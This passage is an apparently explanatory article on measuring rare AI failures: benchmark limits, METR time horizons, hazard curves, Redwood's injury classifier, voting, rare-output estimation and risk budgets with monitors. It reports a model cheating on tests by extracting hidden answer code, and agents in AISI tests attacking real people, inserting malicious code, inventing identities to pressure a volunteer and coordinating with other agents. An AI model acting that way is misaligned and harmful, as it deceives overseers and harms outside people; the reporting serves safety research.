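| 3% | Unsanctioned action on the live internet, GPT-5.6 Sol with filters off | July 2026 | Test run | Potentially harmful |
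| 1.5% | False alarm in breast screening, radiologists with AI | 2026 | Woman without cancer | Mildly harmful |
| 1 in 1.5 million | Crash with any injury, Waymo | To June 2026 | Mile | Harmful |
| 1 in 90 million | Crash with serious injury or death, Waymo | To June 2026 | Mile | Harmful |

The last row shows perhaps the rarest harm anyone has measured directly for a system built around neural networks. The estimate is based on only three crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 31 million miles to one per 440 million. Estimates of rarer outputs from language models exist, but they rely on indirect methods.

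No row falls between 1.5 percent and one in 1.5 million. The gap comes partly from the units, since the Waymo rows are per mile and the OpenAI rows are per task. A mile at 25 mph takes about two and a half minutes, while an OpenAI research task would take a person hours. The chance of an injury crash on a ten-mile taxi ride is about one in 150,000. The Waymo rows also count crashes of the whole service, while the OpenAI rows count tasks that an agent did not complete on its own, before anyone corrected its work.

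Error rates can also vary widely within one row. OpenAI's agents failed at 21 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 65 percent of those that involved launching one, and 75 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. For the same assessment, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives failure rates of 31 percent for communication and 42 percent for analysis. The average of these rates would be of little use to a manager deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised.

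### Too few questions and too many wrong answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with an answer key or an automatic check. If a model answers 1,000 questions without a mistake, the rule of three implies only that its error rate on such questions is below 0.3 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million questions without a mistake.

The answer key also has mistakes. If 2 percent of the answers in a key of 1,000 are wrong, a perfect model would appear to make 20 mistakes, and a model that actually gets one question in 1,000 wrong would appear to make about 21. Their scores would be too close to distinguish the two models. To measure an error rate of 10⁻⁴ with 30,000 questions, testers would need a key with fewer than about three wrong answers.

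*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found that such label errors are pervasive and hide real model failures. A developer who sees a score of 98 percent may blame the remaining 2 percent on errors in the answer key. Vendrow and colleagues revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous items, creating what they called "platinum" benchmarks. The best models still failed on some simple tasks, including elementary-level math word problems. They also performed consistently poorly on certain patterns of problem, which suggests that some failures are systematic.

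Testers can save work by rechecking only the questions where the model and the answer key disagree. If a model disagrees with 1 percent of a 30,000-answer key, they have 300 questions to review. This finds correct answers that the key marks wrong, but it misses questions where the model and the key give the same wrong answer. That can easily happen if the model learned from data with the same mistakes.

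Removing faulty tasks from a benchmark can also leave it very small. τ-bench tests agents on simulated customer service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of its original 50 airline tasks, leaving 26. An agent that completed all 26 would have shown only that its failure rate is below about 11 percent. Running each task many times would not lower that bound much, because repeated runs reveal little about how the agent would do on other tasks.

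### Fifteen agents and twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied how dependably agents behave on those 26 tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some tools fail on purpose. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work. From the results they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

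- Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources (four measures).
- Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds after the tools, data formats or wording change (three measures).
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results (three measures).
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, and how badly (two measures).

Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. On τ-bench, reliability improved moderately over the two years, and on GAIA it barely improved. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many were still sensitive to harmless rewording of the instructions.

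Calibration, the match between stated confidence and success rate, improved noticeably in recent models. However, an agent can be perfectly calibrated without helping a user decide which answers to check, for example if it succeeds on 80 percent of its tasks and always reports 80 percent confidence. The ability to distinguish successes from failures generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

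Part of the lag behind accuracy may come from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that fails all five attempts at a task scores 1 for consistency, the same as one that succeeds on all five. A better model that solves the task three times out of five scores only 0.04. A model's consistency score can therefore fall as it begins to solve hard tasks and becomes more useful. Rabanser and colleagues intended this because they wanted measures that don't depend on accuracy, and an agent that always fails is predictable. But users may see fewer failures over time even if the score stays flat.

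The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The safety score multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in one run out of 100 gets the same score as one that commits a low-severity violation in four runs out of 100. Aviation's method would set a separate, much stricter limit for serious violations. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score so that good average behaviour can't hide rare severe failures.

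A language model also judged whether an agent had broken a rule. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean runs, no number of runs would reveal a violation rate far below 1 percent unless people checked the flags. The sample, 26 tasks with five attempts at each, is also too small to measure a rate that low.

### Time horizons and failures per hour

None of these rates is per hour, the unit that aviation uses. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs. METR gives an agent more than a hundred software tasks, normally running each six times, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The 50 percent horizon is the task length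 at which the fitted success rate is 50 percent.

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR put the model's 50 percent time horizon at 16 hours or more. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to turn a horizon into a failure rate. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains, as it would if the task were a long chain of steps and any failed step ruined the whole. This chance is called the hazard. If it has a constant value λ per hour, the probability of completing a task of t hours is

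S(t) = e^(−λt)

For a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, the failure rate λ is ln 2 ÷ 16, or about 0.043 failures per hour. That is about 43 million times aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Across the confidence interval for the horizon, the ratio ranges from 13 million to 82 million.

The ratio is easy to misread because it compares a task that fails an automatic check with an accident that kills people. If the agent's program fails its tests, somebody usually runs the agent again or fixes the program. The catastrophic failure rate would be 0.043 per hour multiplied by the share of failures that cause a catastrophe. That share could be at most one in 43 million to meet aviation's limit, and METR's tasks can't provide an estimate of it. The share may be very small for an agent that suggests code to a programmer, but it would be much larger if the same agent were changing the settings of a power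 grid with nobody checking.

METR's hours are also different because they measure the time a human would need. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, and an agent that worked five times as fast would fail about 0.2 times per hour of elapsed time.

A completed task is not necessarily a safe one. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Assuming a constant hazard, the same runs imply either 0.061 or less than 0.003 failures per hour. METR did not consider either horizon a reliable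 measure.

### Testing the constant hazard

Ord's model predicts that an agent's 80 percent horizon should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 0.322, of its 50 percent horizon. For Mythos Preview that is about 5.2 hours, but the measured figure is about 3.1. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, which predicts 19 minutes at 80 percent, and METR measured 15. Ord considered that difference within the margin of error. Still, both measured horizons were shorter than predicted, which means the agents failed on short tasks more often than the model predicts.

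In OpenAI's figures, too, agents did better on long tasks than their results on shorter ones would suggest. The longer group of research tasks takes about twice as long as the shorter one, so a constant hazard would square the success rate, reducing it from 46 percent to about 21 percent. The estimated rate was 35 percent.

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

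S(t) = e^(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is lower, the hazard falls as a task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

The choice of curve hardly affects the 50 percent horizon but greatly affects the horizons at high reliability. The table extends three curves from the Mythos Preview figures. All three pass through 16 hours at 50 percent, and all but the constant-hazard curve also pass through 3.1 hours at 80 percent. The log-logistic curve is the kind METR uses.

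| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |

The curves can differ even more when analysts fit them to all the data instead of two points. Ord gives an example in which the Weibull's 99 percent horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's, and the data do not show which curve to prefer. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. At 99.9 percent, the extrapolated tasks last seconds, and findings from hours of programming probably do not apply to them.

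### Hard moments or hard tasks

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves can't establish that an agent becomes safer as it gets further into a task, even if they show a falling hazard, because each point on them comes from different tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.01 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 0.2 per hour. The average hazard at the start is 0.105. After ten hours it has fallen to about 0.035, although the hazard of each task is unchanged, because the agent has failed most of the hard tasks and the tasks still going are mainly easy ones.

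Repeated runs provide a better test. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task, since both require two hours without a failure. If the hazard fell during a task, failure would be less likely in the second hour, and the single long run would succeed more often than the pair. Zhao applied this test to METR's older set of tasks and found that the pair succeeded more often for the five most advanced models. On the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also assumes that a two-hour task resembles a one-hour task continued for another hour, which METR's data can't confirm.

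Zhao offers two explanations for the result on the older tasks. The hazard may really rise within a task, or human time may only loosely predict what agents find difficult. METR's description of GPT-5 supports the second. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around the model's 50 percent horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been a coin toss, six runs of the same task would have all succeeded or all failed only about 3 percent of the time.

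Most of these failures are therefore tied to particular tasks and recur when the agent tries again, like the systematic failures of ordinary software. Dividing the number of failures by hours of work gives an hourly rate, as in aviation, but that rate may be close to zero for one job and very high for another of the same length.

### Newer tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic checks, but METR is running out of hard ones. Only five of the 228 take a human 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that to put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model can't do. For Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

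In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Progress on tasks that a computer can check remained exponential.

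Agents may be much less reliable at ordinary work than at checkable tasks. Under a constant hazard of 0.043 per hour, an agent would fail about 12 percent of three-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents failed 54 percent of research tasks of about that length. The comparison is loose because the two figures are for different models and OpenAI's is the company's own estimate. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can handle, and that the gap is growing. By OpenAI's estimate, however, its agents' success rate on the shorter group of tasks doubled between March and October 2026.

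### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

AISI's incident involved errors that could have hurt people outside the test, whereas failing to finish a research task mostly wastes time. In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents try to solve security challenges, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models 122 times in total. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and stopped the tests within about an hour.

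In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions and has found no resulting real-world harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 15 percent if the runs were independent. They were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The runs also mixed models that behaved differently. Nine of the ten came from Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, and one came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. The other five models had none in 44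 runs combined, which is too few to rule out a rate of several percent.

AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive by giving the agents open internet access, switching off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that normally block dangerous activity), and not telling the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules, but in others an agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to follow them. AISI says these configurations are not commercially available and there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

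To turn 8.2 percent into a rate for ordinary use, an analyst would need to know how often users create situations like the test and how often the filters would fail to stop the agent. If one run in 10,000 resembled the test, and filters stopped 90 percent of the unsanctioned behaviour, the rate from those situations would be

0.082 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷ per run

If one run in 100 resembled the test and filters stopped only half, the rate would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴, 500 times the lower estimate. AISI's test measured neither factor, and unsanctioned actions in other situations would add to the total. Even the lower estimate would mean about one such run a day for a service with a million daily runs.

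AISI's result is still useful for finding out what the models can do. The agents deceived people without being told to, which AISI had not anticipated. It has since begun adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run and tighter controls on internet access, so a lower rate in its next tests could come from these changes rather than from better-behaved models.

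## Experiments aimed at very rare failures in language models

A few experiments with language models have aimed at failure rates far below what ordinary benchmarks can measure. Some researchers tried to build a system that almost never fails, and others tried to estimate how often a model fails without waiting for the failures to happen.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, used story continuations that injure a character as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of two language models. The first read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The second, a classifier, scored the new sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to introduce a physical injury to a character. If the score was too high, the system discarded the sentence and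 the first model wrote another.

Ziegler and colleagues trained the classifier on 166,210 story excerpts labelled by contractors. They then used adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model fail and developers add those inputs to the training data. Contractors wrote sentences describing injuries that the classifier passed as safe, at first unaided and later with software that helped them revise their examples. Another language model paraphrased the examples to enlarge the collection.

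The team set the classifier's threshold at a score of about 0.002, far below the natural boundary of 0.5 between safe and injurious. At that level the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts. These rejections mattered little, because the first model could always write another sentence, and human raters judged the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. Many systems can't use such a strict filter. An aircraft's landing guidance, for example, can't discard a quarter of its correct answers and wait for better ones.

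Ziegler and colleagues tested the classifier on 100,033 new excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The final version missed two, which is 0.08 percent of the injuries, or one miss in 50,000 excerpts. The 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per excerpt. But the original classifier, without any adversarial training, also missed two when the team gave it a similarly strict threshold. With so few misses, there could still be a real difference between the two classifiers. The team would have needed roughly 2 million excerpts, each labelled by at least two people, to have a good chance of detecting that the miss rate had halved.

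Adversarial training made failures harder to find deliberately. Contractors using the software took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the software, they took 20 and 44 minutes. A contractor reading one random excerpt a minute would need about 830 hours to find a miss by the final classifier. The difference is so large because people trying to make the system fail create a very different operational profile from random excerpts.

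Ziegler was more critical a few months later. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), posted under his username, he said the team had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never described an injury. He also regretted the positive tone of Redwood's first announcement. After publication, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the software and produced a sentence describing a character's violent death. The classifier gave it a score of 0.001, low enough to pass.

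dmz attributed part of the failure to the training examples. The team had asked contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases in which the injury was only implied, and the classifier trained on few blatant ones. He also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of this particular kind of attack. He did not conclude that adversarial training can't work, because the team had made mistakes that a later project could correct.

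The task also limited what the team could learn. A small model may miss an injury because it misunderstands the sentence, and a larger model would do so less often. The catastrophes that worry Redwood most, such as an AI system breaking into the data centre that runs it, require skill, and a system with that skill could in principle avoid the catastrophe by not attempting it. A miss rate that comes mostly from misunderstanding is therefore weak evidence about how often a very capable system would do something harmful.

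### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to correct a language model's mistakes, leaving the model's own error rate roughly unchanged. They tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

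MAKER calls the model separately for every move. Each call contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The system repeats the call until one answer leads every other answer by k votes, then uses that answer as the starting point for the next move.

Let p be the chance that one call gives the right answer, and q = 1 − p the chance that it gives a wrong one. Suppose, pessimistically, that all the wrong answers are identical, so that they don't split their votes. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, and its probability is

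pʷ⁺ᵏ × qʷ

If every right vote in that sequence becomes a wrong one and the reverse, the wrong answer ends k ahead instead, with probability

qʷ⁺ᵏ × pʷ

The second probability is (q/p)ᵏ times the first, whatever the value of w. Every winning sequence has a losing counterpart of this kind, so adding them all up gives

P(wrong answer wins) ÷ P(right answer wins) = (q/p)ᵏ

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that made an error on about one move in 1,000. At that rate, each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong decision about 1,000 times less likely.

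| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 10⁻³ | Effectively zero |
| 2 votes | 10⁻⁶ | 35% |
| 3 votes | 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and the system solved the puzzle without a wrong move. Most moves needed only three valid answers. The number of answers needed per move also grows slowly with the puzzle's length, since a puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead only about one vote larger.

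The voting works because each call covers only one move. If a call had to produce 10,000 moves in a row, only about one call in 22,000 would get them all right. The system would need a very large number of calls to get even two correct answers, and more to give the correct answer a lead of three votes.

The calculation depends on errors being independent, but repeated calls to one model can fail together, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. This is limited evidence of independence because the sample was small. If errors were independent, the model would get the same move wrong twice in about one in a million moves. By the rule of three, finding no double errors in 10,000 moves shows only that the rate is below three in 10,000, a limit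 300 times higher than the expected rate.

Errors in the full run were somewhat dependent on one another. If they had been independent, the first two answers would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. The number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues included very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. The model's error rate rose to about 10 percent on answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words), apparently because its reasoning had become confused. MAKER therefore discards answers that are too long or badly formatted and generates new ones. This removed some of the shared errors, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

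Voting increases the error rate on any step where the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one. If it gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, voting with a required lead of three votes would select that answer 77 percent of the time, and a lead of ten would select it 98 percent of the time. One such step among a million would probably ruin the run. Such steps may be common in harder work, since GPT-5 always failed on about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon.

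If its million moves are treated as independent trials, the completed run shows with 95 percent confidence that the error rate after voting is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per move. The figure of 10⁻⁹ in the table comes from multiplication, and confirming it by experiment would take nearly 2,900 flawless runs.

The puzzle is also an unusually favourable case. Every move has one correct answer, so the system can count votes by exact match. The moves are similar, and a short prompt can contain everything the model needs to choose the next one. Because the correct moves were known in advance, Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate on a sample and choose the required lead before paying for the full run. They also supplied the strategy, and if it had contained a mistake, every call would have repeated it and voting would not have helped.

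Much real work has none of these advantages. Two good plans for a software project may have little in common, and somebody first has to work out how to split the project into small steps. Meyerson and colleagues tested only the carrying out of a plan, which they distinguish from coming up with the ideas behind it. They report promising early results from a version that divides up multiplication problems by itself, but multiplication problems also have a single correct answer.

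### Estimating rates too low to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to measure rare behaviour without changing it. They asked how likely a small model is to choose a particular token next when its input is random. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random Spanish words. For each kind, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities. They then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and tested whether other methods could estimate these probabilities from only 65,536 runs. With ordinary sampling, most of the selected tokens would not appear in so few runs.

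One approach is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose the new distribution makes the relevant inputs 10,000 times more frequent, and 1 percent of the runs then produce the target token. The estimated probability under the original distribution is

0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 10⁻⁶

In practice each input has its own correction factor. Wu and Hilton tried two versions of the method. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately, and the other also allows for combinations of tokens. The simpler version did better on smaller models, and the second did better on larger ones.

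Importance sampling depends on finding the inputs that cause the rare output. If the search misses an important group of them, the estimate is usually too low, and if it finds none, the estimate is zero. Some inputs are practically impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can work back to the input. No search would find an input with a particular code, but treating the codes as random gives an easy estimate of how likely that code is.

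The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an example of the rare output. Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally. Wu and Hilton's main version records the activations just before the output for each input and splits each set into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimated probability of the target token is the share of these artificial cases that would produce it.

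This method is accurate only if the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton chose the split so that the parts were uncorrelated, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. For example, both may take extreme values on the same unusual inputs. Engineers face the same problem when they multiply the failure probabilities of a device and its backup.

Both versions of importance sampling gave more accurate estimates than activation extrapolation, and all three beat the best constant guess. Before scoring, however, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use. They did this partly because their score was undefined for an estimate of zero.

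Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that needs no such adjustment. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

They also introduced a method that splits one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations and keeps those that bring the model closest to choosing the target token. It then copies these, varies the copies slightly and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the population passes each of nine thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹. The varied copies must resemble activations that real inputs would produce, so the method relies on a statistical description fitted to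 real activations. For hexadecimal strings, the fit was poor and some estimates were far too low.

Parulekar and Liu's estimates were less biased than those from activation extrapolation, but they varied more from token to token. Their method matched or beat activation extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but did worse when underestimates counted much more heavily. A safety assessor would usually prefer an overestimate, since an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

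These methods can estimate probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, but so far only for single tokens, small models and inputs whose distribution is known exactly. Researchers could measure the accuracy of the estimates because they could also run the models billions of times. Some doubt remained even then, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. The same check on a large model writing long answers would take far more computation. Without it, an assessor would have to trust the method's assumptions without testing them at such low probabilities.

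Other recent work deals with longer outputs. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Angell and colleagues (2026) for estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed question. The method alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then uses importance sampling to correct for the change. It needs far fewer samples than asking the unaltered model repeatedly, but the estimate applies only to that question.

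### Forecasting from small tests

A developer also needs to know what will happen when many people ask many different questions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this from a test with far fewer queries. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that normally gets a safe answer may occasionally get a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. It can be measured even if the model gives only safe answers in an ordinary test.

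The queries with the highest elicitation probabilities account for much of the risk, and a larger set of queries is likely to include worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. In a hypothetical example, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries would have an elicitation probability of about 0.002.

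| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

In practice, the trend is fitted to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. The justification comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics which shows that the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of a few standard patterns. The forecast relies on the data following one particular pattern, and on the test being large enough for that pattern to appear.

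Jones and colleagues tried the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72 percent were, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries.

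Most of these results concern the probability that a model will produce one exact sentence, which researchers can calculate without sampling any answers. Measuring how often a model gives harmful answers of any kind takes more computation because it requires sampling. Jones and colleagues did this by asking a smaller Claude model 10,000 questions and sampling at least 100 answers to each. The forecasts remained accurate, and were right 75 percent of the time about whether any query would get a harmful answer more than half the time.

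This method uses test data more efficiently than the extrapolation Butler and Finelli examined, which used only failures that had already occurred. Elicitation probabilities also give information about queries that have not yet produced a failure in an ordinary test. The evidence supports forecasts for the worst query in roughly 100,000, often to within a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues say deployed models process billions of queries a day, and the evidence doesn't extend to that scale. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the trend over six orders of magnitude, twice the longest range they tried.

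The method also requires that people ask the same kinds of question after release as in the test. Attackers are likely to ask different ones, because they change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users may find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during deployment with real queries. If the highest elicitation probability rose gradually, a developer could then see this and restrict the model before a harmful answer became likely.

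## How reliable high-stakes AI deployments would need to be

An estimate of a model's failure rate is useful only if someone has decided what rate is acceptable. One way to decide is to start with a tolerable number of disasters and calculate the highest acceptable probability of a disaster on each occasion when one could happen, as British regulators did for Concorde.

### A risk budget

Suppose that society would tolerate one catastrophe in a thousand years from an AI service whose agents take a billion actions a year. If any of those actions could cause the catastrophe, the allowance for each is

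10⁻³ per year ÷ 10⁹ actions per year = 10⁻¹² per action

By the rule of three, confirming this would take 3 trillion trials without a failure. But most actions, such as reading a file or drafting an email, can't do great harm. If only one in 10,000 can, the agents take 100,000 dangerous actions a year, and the allowance for each of those is

10⁻³ ÷ 10⁵ = 10⁻⁸

Now add an independent safeguard, such as a monitor that blocks harmful actions and misses one in 1,000. A catastrophe then requires the agent and the safeguard to fail together, so the agent alone may fail on

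10⁻⁸ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵

of its dangerous actions, or one in 100,000. Showing this with 95 percent confidence still takes 300,000 failure-free trials that represent the dangerous actions in real use. The service would need three years to take that many, and developers usually replace a model sooner, so most of the trials would have to be simulations.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Allowed failures per dangerous action | Clean trials needed |
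|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| One catastrophe in 10,000 years | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| A billion actions a day | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 110 million |
| One action in 100 is dangerous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| One action in a million is dangerous | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| No safeguard | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
| One agent failure in ten also disables the safeguard | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Only one unblocked failure in 100 does irreversible harm | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |

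The tolerated rate of catastrophes is a value judgment, and the rate allowed for each service depends on how many services there are. If 100 services were each allowed one catastrophe in a thousand years, together they could cause one every ten years on average.

The share of dangerous actions is probably the easiest number for a developer to change, because the developer can deny an agent permission to move money or delete backups. But the calculation assumes that all the other actions are harmless. If each of the remaining 999.9 million had a one in a trillion chance of causing the catastrophe, together they would use up the whole allowance. It can also be hard to tell which actions are dangerous. In AISI's tests, the agents did some of their damage by creating accounts and posting messages, which are usually harmless.

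The safeguard is difficult to test. To show that it misses at most one failure in 1,000, testers would need it to catch 3,000 agent failures, and an agent that only just met its own failure limit would produce about one a year. Testers would therefore have to stage the failures, which may be easier to catch than real ones. If the agent and the monitor are similar language models, the same misleading document might cause both to fail.

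Even in the original example, the agent's allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁵ is a tenth of the lowest that British nuclear assessors usually accept as a claim for a single computer-based system. The agent and the safeguard could instead each fail one time in 10,000, which is within the British limit. However, this relies on multiplying the failure probabilities of two programs, which Littlewood and colleagues warned against.

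### How reliable people are

People already do many dangerous jobs, so their record is another possible source for a limit. Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, argued that people avoid fatal errors far more reliably than deep learning models avoid mistakes. Americans have about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, only one decision in 10 billion is fatal. Similar estimates for other activities are also very low:

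| Activity | Assumption | Fatal or serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Flying an airliner | 100 chances to crash per flight | 1 in 1 billion |
| Cosmetic surgery | 200 chances to kill the patient per operation | 1 in 60 million |
| Recreational shooting | One chance per round fired | 1 in 20 million |
| Serving customers at McDonald's without racial abuse | One incident in ten reaches the news | 1 in 2.5 billion |

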